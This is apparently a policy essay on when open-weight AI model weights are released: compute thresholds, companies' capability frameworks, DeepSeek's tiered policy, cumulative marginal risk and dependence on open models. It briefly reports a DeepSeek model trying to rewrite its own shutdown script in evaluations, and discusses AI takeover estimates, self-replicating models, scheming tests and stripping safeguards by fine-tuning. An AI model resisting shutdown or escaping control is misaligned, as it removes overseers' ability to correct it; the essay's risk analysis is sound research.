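Compute has the practical advantage that a developer can calculate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters active at a time by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the limit. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the limit. Yet DeepSeek reported that V3, which keeps the exemption, beat the Llama model, which falls under the stricter rules, on most of the tests DeepSeek ran.

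The Act allows for such cases, because the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and can also change the threshold. Changes that people make to a model after release are harder to cover. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of that compute, so someone who retrains a model for harm will rarely take on those duties.

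A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the Code acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, so it emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model. The compute threshold works best as an easy way to choose which models should get those measures, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model's weights should stay private.

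### Levels of ability in developers' frameworks

Several companies have defined thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two levels: "High" for models that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" for models that could open up unprecedented ones. The levels apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

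Anthropic, Google and Meta have published similar documents. All four companies revise them, so the table gives the date of each version. It shows the levels for biological weapons, where the wording is easiest to compare.

| Company | Level at which the rules change | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables people with basic technical training to create known threats | Deploys only with sufficient safeguards |
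| Anthropic, as applied in May 2025 | Significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree in making or obtaining weapons and using them | Adds safeguards against misuse and protects the weights better against theft |
| Google, September 2025 | Help to attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Deploys only after reviewing a written case that the release is safe |
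| Meta, February 2025 | "High": significant help towards a catastrophe. "Critical": the model would uniquely enable one | High: does not release. Critical: stops development |

OpenAI and Meta could agree on a model's abilities and still reach different decisions about it because their thresholds are worded differently. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools of 2021, so its threshold stays the same however many capable open models other companies publish. Meta's threshold includes the word "uniquely", so a model that could make a catastrophe possible is not Critical if people could get the same help elsewhere.

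OpenAI's level is not entirely fixed, though, because the company reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An open release by another company could therefore lead OpenAI to loosen its rules. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to announce any adjustment.

In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still said that nobody had set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. OpenAI applied its general levels to gpt-oss. Anthropic publishes no weights, and its policy is mainly about keeping them secure. Meta's framework rules out releasing a High model. This is the most demanding rule in the table for an open developer, because Meta was publishing the weights of its strongest models when it wrote the framework. But *Beyond the Binary* points out that Meta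 then released its most advanced series of open models without publishing an assessment against the framework, which does not commit Meta to publishing one. Outsiders could not tell whether Meta had applied the rule.

Applying the highest level to open weights would leave a developer with little to decide. When OpenAI warned that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its closed model Astra, it said it was taking steps that included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger encryption of the weights, and more monitoring. An open developer could use these steps only until release.

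### DeepSeek's comparison with other models

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its own policy on 3 December. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people could no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. For each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company grades each area separately instead of using an overall ranking. A model that is mediocre in general can therefore be graded in the top tier for hacking.

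| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines (outcomes it treats as unacceptable), mitigation measures, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
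| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No publication unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin below the red lines; the committee must also approve |

DeepSeek approves weights separately from its website and paid interface, so a model that passes for hosted use may still fail for download. The main reason for the separation is the tests without guardrails. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, had found about a week earlier that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and 12% with them. People who download the weights get the model without those filters.

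According to the reporter 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), the fullest account of the policy, DeepSeek's assessors must also record the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

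Comparing a model with others is attractive because testers can run two models on the same tasks and see which does better, whereas nobody knows which score corresponds to a real catastrophe. Comparison also fits the logic of marginal risk.

The weakness is that the thresholds depend on other developers' models, so each release can lower the scrutiny that the next one gets. If the strongest open model scores 50 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 60, a DeepSeek model that scores 55 belongs in L2 and needs the committee's approval. But if a rival releases an open model that scores 56 the day before, the same DeepSeek model drops to L1, although its abilities have not changed.

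The top tier, L3, may also seldom apply. If open models keep trailing closed ones by some months, DeepSeek's models could become far more capable every year without ever reaching it. The red-line analysis for L2 would then be the only check that does not depend on what rivals have released, and L2's conditions do not include a documented safety margin.

GLM-5.3's results show how much the choice of test would matter. The model matched Mythos 5, a leading closed model, at finding software flaws but was far behind at turning them into attacks. Within the same risk area, a DeepSeek model with those results would be in L3 by one test and L2 by the other.

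DeepSeek's staff would settle such a case by judgement. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy sets no fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin. DeepSeek separates the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Of the five parts of a usable threshold, the policy is strong on consequences and weak on independent testing.

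### Two thresholds and two kinds of risk

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research argued in 2025 that the case for openness changes at two levels of model capability, and perhaps not in the direction most people expect.

At the lower level, which comes from Anthropic's policy, a model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt estimated that releasing open models at this level would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only closed models with good safeguards had the ability. Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. He thought such open models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1%.

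Those inputs give 30,000 deaths a year if the added chance is exactly 0.1%. Reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about a third of a percentage point, or some pandemics worse than Covid. Greenblatt called the estimate very uncertain because it depends on how many people who are even slightly competent would attempt an attack. A first AI-assisted attack might also inspire others.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year amount to $100 billion to $1 trillion in damage. Greenblatt doubted that publishing the weights would add that much to the world economy compared with offering the same model through an interface. If misuse were the only concern, openness should stop at the lower level.

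He nevertheless thought that releases at this level were probably good on balance, because they might make it less likely that AI systems eventually take control from humans. He put the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity that dies from it and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20%. Open weights could help by letting researchers outside the big companies retrain a capable model, study its internal workings and use versions that never refuse, and by showing the public and politicians what AI can do.

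This argument depends mostly on the size of the numbers. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion deaths. If a year of open releases reduced that expected toll by one part in 16,000, it would save as many lives as Greenblatt thinks it would take. Someone who believes the toll is a thousand times smaller would need openness to cut it by about 6% a year, which is a lot for outside research to achieve. Greenblatt did not try to calculate the benefit, and he acknowledged it was harder to establish than the deaths.

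Readers of the argument questioned how much open releases help safety research. One had looked for safety studies that used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and found very few. Researchers mostly used much smaller models, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. If small models are enough for this research, developers could publish those and keep the strongest models closed until small models become dangerous as well. Developers would also lose few customers by filtering virology out of a small model's training data. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use models of about 70 billion parameters, which were fairly close to the frontier, and that he expected them to move to larger ones. He agreed that open releases might not matter much for safety research.

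Closed companies could weaken his case by giving outside safety researchers deeper access to their models, because open weights would then add less. His case also depends on the world handling advanced AI badly. He wrote that if governments and companies were competent, the benefits of open weights would probably not justify the deaths.

A model reaches Greenblatt's upper level when it can substantially speed up AI research, which he put at about 1.5 times faster progress in algorithms, or when it can copy itself to new computers, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Beyond that, openness would probably increase the danger of losing control, because anyone could run such a model and nobody could shut down every copy. Misuse would get worse around the same time, as models began to help experts design new weapons. Greenblatt was still unsure whether campaigning against releases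 at that level would be worthwhile, since he expected companies and governments to have stopped them on their own by then.

He did not campaign for open releases at the lower level either. He thought a company that published such a model would be acting aggressively towards everyone else unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. He wanted open developers to at least filter virology data from training and press for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. He advised people who worry most about AI takeover not to spend political effort opposing these releases, and to hold companies to the policies they had already announced.

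Whether openness affects loss of control is in dispute. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* leaves loss of control out of its list of risks that openness amplifies, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. But loss of control is one of the four areas DeepSeek tests before publishing weights.

### Release in stages

The proposals so far mostly concern whether to publish the weights, but others add intermediate steps. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the risk stays acceptable even after someone has removed the model's refusals or retrained it for harm, and the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, gives vetted researchers and auditors access first, restricts downloads to approved users,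 or offers the model only through an interface while testing continues. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are out, society's defences are the only remaining protection.

The zone depends on the settings in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and how well society could absorb the harm. Open releases can help society absorb harm, and so raise the limit on open release, if defenders use them to fix weaknesses faster than attackers find them.

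The framework divides potential misusers of a model into four groups: ordinary users who copy published tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can fully retrain a model, and organisations with resources like those of the original developer. The least skilled users pose more risk than their own abilities suggest, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the result. Publishing the weights gives all four groups access at once, which is the framework's main argument for setting lower limits on open models than on closed ones.

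The framework does not specify how much lower. It gives no test score or probability, and it calls for a single judgement that weighs all four considerations instead of a separate test for each. Two developers could apply it honestly to the same model and choose different zones.

*Beyond the Binary* also proposes tiers, but it puts the burden of proof on developers, who should open a model only if they have credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. DeepSeek's policy, by contrast, requires only an ordinary assessment before the release of a model weaker than the best open one. The stricter standard in *Beyond the Binary* would hold back many models that are probably harmless, because tests are much better at revealing danger than at proving safety.

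The intermediate steps also have limits. Restricting downloads to approved users works only until one of them shares the file, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. Giving access through an interface or in a controlled setting, as Z.ai did for its security partners before publishing GLM-5.3, is safer because the developer keeps the weights. Neither measure makes eventual publication easier to undo.

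### Which levels models have reached

Closed models have crossed several of these thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave significant help with biological and similar weapons, so it applied the safeguards for that level. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity when it released the model in February 2026. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical model. OpenAI had concluded from its evaluations that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

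In November, METR reported a speedup at Anthropic that it thought came mostly from AI's help with research. This suggests that closed models may also be near Greenblatt's upper level. The comparison is loose, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while Greenblatt wrote about algorithmic progress.

The EU's compute threshold is the only one that open models have indisputably crossed. Llama 3.1 passed it in 2024, but crossing it is weak evidence of danger. In cybersecurity, the evidence suggests that open models have reached OpenAI's High level. AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as GPT-5.3-Codex at narrow hacking tasks. A model can also qualify as High by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice, which GLM-5.3 did when it attacked Firefox. OpenAI would presumably not release a model with that ability without safeguards, but Z.ai published the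 weights.

Critical is another matter. GLM-5.3 broke into one browser and failed against another, which falls short of many well-protected systems.

In biology, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below its High threshold even after malicious retraining. Newer open models have since matched or passed the closed models of mid-2025 on a written test of molecular biology. If open developers had to rule out serious help, which Anthropic could not do in May 2025, some would now have difficulty doing so. A closed developer can adopt this cautious standard because it can remove the extra safeguards later if better evidence arrives, but an open developer that applied it would have to forgo the release.

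### Whether thresholds come after the fact

Critics suspect that companies draw these lines around models they already have. If so, a threshold would describe past decisions and constrain nothing.

OpenAI's record partly supports the suspicion. It defined Critical in April 2025, about sixteen months before it said that Astra might qualify, so it did not invent the level to suit the model. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the 2025 version, noted at the time that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI developed those responses as Astra approached the level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had neared the level, and was adding monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. These changes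 made OpenAI's controls stricter, but a company that decides its response under commercial pressure could as easily loosen them.

Open developers have less of a track record. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August and its framework with Concordia AI in November. The framework cites the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, so Z.ai is judging its own release. DeepSeek published its tiers in December, months after it released V4-Pro. Neither document applied to the open releases that caused the most concern in 2026.

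A threshold can be changed in good faith, since one that could never change would preserve any mistakes in the original. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons was a guess about which abilities would matter. The results of the Active Site trial might be a reason to raise it, although the threshold concerns people with some scientific training, whom the trial mostly left out.

A developer that revises its release rule can show that the change is honest rather than convenient by publishing the evidence and making the change before it tests the model it would affect. DeepSeek has a chance to show this with its next model, the first to reach a release decision with the tiers already in place. Its policy requires every model card to summarize the evaluation results and give the reasons for the release decision.

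## Why many small increases can add up

Comparing a new model with the models already available works well for judging one release, but it can miss the combined effect of a series of releases. Every open model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so each developer can truthfully show that its own release adds little risk while the total risk keeps climbing.

In the earlier example, 1,000 people attempt an attack each year, and 0.10% of them succeed. Suppose ten developers then publish one model each, and each model raises the success rate by 0.02 percentage points. All ten follow the same rule, which forbids any release that adds more than 0.5 successes a year.

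| Releases so far | Success rate | Successes per year | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.12% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.14% | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.16% | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.20% | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.30% | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

All ten releases pass, but together they triple yearly damage from $10 million to $30 million, at $10 million per success. A single release that raised the rate from 0.10% to 0.30% would have added 2.0 successes a year and failed the rule. The rule therefore favors companies that publish a slightly better model every month over those that save a year of improvements for one release.

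Each of the ten developers does the arithmetic correctly. If R₀ is the yearly risk before the first release and R₁, R₂ and so on are the risks after each release, the developers calculate R₁ − R₀, R₂ − R₁ and so on up to R₁₀ − R₉. When we add these differences, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving R₁₀ − R₀. This is the full increase, which no developer had reason to calculate.

Imprecise tests make the problem worse. Suppose a hacking test has a margin of error of four points and each new model scores two points higher than the last. Every developer can report that its model is indistinguishable from the best one already available, but the tenth model scores 20 points higher than the model that came before the first.

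The increases add up only to the extent that new releases raise the success rate faster than defenders lower it. If each release adds 0.02 percentage points and defenders remove the same amount before the next one, the rate stays at about 0.10% however many models come out.

### OpenAI's warning about its own test

Wallace and colleagues wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Otherwise, they warned, a series of releases could gradually bring open models to the High or Critical levels in OpenAI's rules without any one release causing a clear jump in risk. They also thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

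OpenAI gave the comparison with existing models more weight than it had in earlier releases because it could do little about an open model after publication. But because publication can't be reversed, each published model also stays in the baseline permanently, which makes the total risk hard to reduce. A developer that matched gpt-oss's leading score on laboratory troubleshooting a month later could have reported no increase over existing models.

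### How Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling

A year later, Thinking Machines, another American company, relied on the same kind of comparison. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains why the company published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. Neither was among the most capable models of the time, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

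Its own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could use that knowledge. The staff also tried direct requests for harmful content, tasks that involved using tools, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI looked at conversations with vulnerable people, including those at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being evaluated. The company itself fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous someone could make them. It concluded that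 the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

This was more thorough than the assessments of most open models. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. Ease of use affects how many people attempt an attack, which test scores do not measure.

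The company wrote that failing to advance the frontier of dangerous abilities was "important but not sufficient". Its conclusion still depended on what other developers had already published. The same test results would probably have looked worse a year earlier, when the best open models were weaker.

### The open releases of 2026

The releases that year show how fast the comparison can change. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), listed four key open-weight releases up to August: GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July, and GLM-5.3 in August. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out in April. In about four months, open models went from trailing a seven-month-old closed model at hacking AISI's simulated network to building exploits about as often as Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's test.

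Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was a large improvement on every earlier open model, and a careful comparison with them would have shown that. A large step like this also raises the baseline for later models, so a developer that published an equally capable model in October could have reported that it added almost nothing. DeepSeek's tiers would treat such a model less strictly for the same reason.

### Rules that let developers relax

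Several safety policies use this shifting baseline. For example, OpenAI's policy allows it to loosen its safeguards after a rival's dangerous release only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and only if its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the minimum it sets drops when the rival's standards drop. The condition on overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because once a rival has published a dangerous model, the risk is already higher and any one company's relaxation adds little to it. If five companies each weakened their safeguards for that reason, each could be right about its own effect, and the total risk could still rise a good deal.

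Anthropic has given the fullest explanation of why a company might rely on such comparisons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that approach when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attributes this change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research.

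PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The person who led the rewriting of the policy defended it in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also accepts that readers could easily have taken the old policy as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

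The new policy's reporting rules make reliance on marginal risk more visible, but they do not limit the total risk. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the company judges that the industry's AI systems pose a high absolute risk, and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to competitors, the report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with theirs. The report must also set out the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve the report.

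#### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code, lightens some duties depending on how a model compares with others. Developers who sign the chapter must protect unpublished weights from theft, unless the model is less capable than at least one downloadable model. The exception is reasonable, because a thief would gain little from a weaker model. But a model could be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, and the clause does not specify how to judge such a case.

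A second provision covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error, but the developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer can then skip independent outside testing and need not publish a summary of its risk report.

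The developer must know the reference model well enough to have assessed it fully, so its own earlier models qualify more easily than a rival's. The reference model must also have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The Code does not make clear whether a model that went through the lighter route counts as fully assessed. If it does, a developer could use each model as the reference for the next and let minor increases build up. Otherwise, every comparison goes back to a model that completed the full assessment, and the increases cannot build up in the same way.

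In either case, the Code contains a check that does not depend on other models. Developers must define levels of ability for each major risk, judge whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin, and hold back a model that fails, but they choose the levels themselves.

The AI Act, the law behind the Code, also defines systemic risk partly by comparison with other models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter explained that the term concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They expected only five to 15 companies to fall under the strictest duties, and urged the Commission to update the compute threshold before it covered hundreds of models. If the Commission follows that advice by raising the threshold as models improve, a model with dangerous abilities could fall outside those duties simply because other models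 had overtaken it.

### When any one of ten developers can release

Even if most developers recognise that a model is too dangerous to publish, one of them may still publish it. If ten developers could each publish such a model, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If each developer makes this decision every six months with the same odds, the chance over two years is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or more than 98%. Ten is a realistic number, since the models in Lambert's lecture come from more than ten organisations.

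The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and they share the same good intentions but judge the action's value differently. The most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more likely that person is to act on a mistaken judgment. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publishing the finding is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

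Suppose that publishing a model would do net harm, and that developers' estimates of its value follow a bell curve centered on the true value. If the harm equals 1.28 standard deviations, one developer in ten will wrongly think that publication is beneficial. This produces the 10% in the example even if no developer is greedy or careless.

Bostrom and colleagues recommended that people in this position defer more to the group, for instance by sharing evidence or accepting a collective decision. The developers in the example could also require a stronger case before publishing. If each published only when its estimate of the net benefit exceeded zero by about one standard deviation, the chance that any of the ten published the harmful model would fall from 65% to about 10%. If publication were instead as beneficial as it was harmful in the first case, each developer would still publish with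 a probability of about 60%, so at least one almost certainly would.

The calculation assumes that developers make independent mistakes, but they read the same research and often run the same tests, so they are more likely to be wrong together. That reduces the chance that one developer alone releases a model by mistake, but increases the chance that they all make the same mistake. Commercial pressure makes a lone mistaken release more likely, because a company that profits from publishing considers its own gain as well as the public benefit.

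A lone release is not always an example of the unilateralist's curse, which applies only if the release did more harm than good. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted, but the evidence up to the end of October does not settle whether that release did.

### Four ways to limit the total

One remedy is to compare every release with a baseline from a fixed date, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does with its 2021 baseline for help to novices. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the comparison for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In the table, a baseline fixed before the first release would rule out the third release, because by then the models together would have added 0.6 successes a year.

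A fixed baseline becomes more artificial every year. Suppose an eleventh developer wants to publish a model that is no better than the tenth developer's. The fixed baseline would attribute all 2.0 added successes to this release, although it adds none. Testing also gets harder, because people in a trial would have to work with the tools of 2021 even though the internet has changed since. OpenAI's levels for hacking don't specify a baseline date.

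Under a cumulative limit, each release would count only for its own increase in risk, so the eleventh developer would not be held responsible for other developers' releases. All the increases together would count toward one shared limit. If that limit were one extra success a year, the first five releases in the table would reach it, and the eleventh could still go ahead because it adds nothing. DeepSeek's assessors already have to record cumulative contributions.

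Someone would have to track the total increase across companies and countries, and developers might rush to use the allowance before their rivals did. Errors in the estimates would also add up. If each estimate of an increase has an independent margin of error of 0.3 successes, the total of ten estimates has a margin of about 0.95. Developers could avoid this build-up cheaply by testing each new model directly against the best open model from a year or two earlier, as well as the current best open model.

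An absolute ceiling is simpler still, because it forbids publishing any model above a certain level, regardless of what other models are available. A ceiling of 0.20% in the example would stop every release after the fifth. But it is hard to decide where danger begins. Once someone has released a model above the ceiling, the rule also blocks models that would add no further risk, which is when companies are most tempted to make exceptions like OpenAI's.

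The remaining option is to put extra duties on developers who advance the open frontier. The duties would apply to releases that change what attackers can do, but not to developers who are only catching up. In 2026 they would have applied to Z.ai in August but probably not to Thinking Machines in July. Anthropic has made a similar promise for its closed models. If it is clearly ahead with a model that could largely automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

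Extra duties work only if small advances trigger them. If only a material increase triggers them, all ten developers in the table avoid them. The duties must also make it possible to refuse a release, or the leader will just file more paperwork before publishing. The best combination is probably an absolute ceiling for the leader and a lighter test for followers that includes a comparison with an older model.

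### Whether holding back achieves anything

The usual objection is that withholding a model's weights achieves nothing because someone else will publish an equivalent model anyway. This is often true for a developer that is catching up to others. If an equally good open model is already available and the new one is no easier to misuse, withholding it prevents almost no harm, and users lose whatever it does better, such as running on cheaper hardware.

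The objection is much weaker for a developer who would be first. In the example of ten developers with a 10% chance each, if one firmly decides against publishing, there is still a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine publishes. But there is a 39% chance that none of them does, so the refusal prevents a substantial share of the expected harm. Even if a rival is certain to publish six months later, defenders gain six months to repair the software that an attacker would target.

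Developers can also make the objection true by acting on it. If two developers are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can say that its own release adds no risk because the other will publish anyway. Both then publish, and neither accepts responsibility for harm that would not have happened if both had held back.

Conditional promises are one way to avoid this buildup of risk. Anthropic says that if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protections and delay its own models until it can. Open developers could promise to withhold models above a certain level of capability as long as the others did the same. Such a promise would be easier to check than one about training or private use, because rivals would notice published weights within hours. But rivals could not reverse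 a release, so the promise would have to deter the first breach.

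## Dependence on open models as an obstacle to later restriction

A threshold works only if someone can still stop the release when a model crosses it. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, gave a reason to doubt this in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what needs controlling. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their work around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

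The "safe now, dangerous later" position advises governments not to restrict open models until tests show a danger. While they wait, more people come to rely on those models. If Collingridge was right, governments will get the evidence that would justify a restriction when a restriction is hardest to impose.

### How dependence builds up

Developers start to depend on an open model when they fine-tune it on their own data, rather than when they download it, because that work is of little use with any other model. They depend on it more once they sell a product built on the result. Engineers learn to run and adapt open models, and scientists publish findings that others can check only with the same weights. Hugging Face (2026) also describes national AI programmes that build on open models.

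The best public figures come from download counts on Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models, which had 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion and American models for 723 million, though Chinese models had taken the lead only in the summer of 2025. In February 2026, 70% of new derived models (fine-tuned or adapted versions) started from a Chinese model, up from 10% in November 2023. Lambert campaigns for more American open models, so the figures support his case, but he and Brand publish the list of models they track.

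Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of the Chinese lead. In August Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads in six months and more than 300,000 derived models. *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* (The Next Web) reports that Hugging Face counted about 2 billion downloads for the year so far and 151,448 derived models. Even 2 billion is nearly five times Google's 418 million and nine times Meta's 227 million (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

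Downloads are a crude measure of dependence. A program that downloads a small model every night to test software adds 365 downloads a year, while a cloud company that copies a large model once and offers it to a million customers adds one. Estimates of Chinese models' share of downloads also vary. Hugging Face put it at 41% over the year to spring 2026, whereas Lambert and Brand's totals give 56%, probably because they counted only language models.

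Scientific papers are better evidence because they show what people did with a model. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles for mentions of language models and trained a program to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight use.

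Much of that use is in China, however. After adjusting for factors such as a paper's date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model. Among papers with no visible link to China, an estimated 9.2% used a Chinese open model and 18.5% used a non-Chinese one. A US rule against Chinese models would therefore disrupt less American science than the headline figures suggest, and much less than a rule against all open models would.

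Companies rarely disclose which model their products use. But Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building its latest product on a model from Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

Dependence on open models also reinforces itself. *Two Loops*, Luong's 2026 paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes how wide use leads developers to improve a model, which attracts more users. People come to rely on the next release as well as the current one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that the expectation of future releases is a chief reason developers choose Chinese models. American companies release open models occasionally and without committing to more, so developers cannot plan around them.

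That supply could end without any action from Washington. Chinese government support has contributed substantially to the spread of open models, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) warns that this support may not continue.

### July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government were again looking for ways to keep such models out. In 2025 officials had considered four measures:

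- putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence;
- issuing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using their models;
- requiring any company that hosted a Chinese model to guarantee its security and accept liability for a breach;
- using powers meant to protect American supply chains against Chinese open models.

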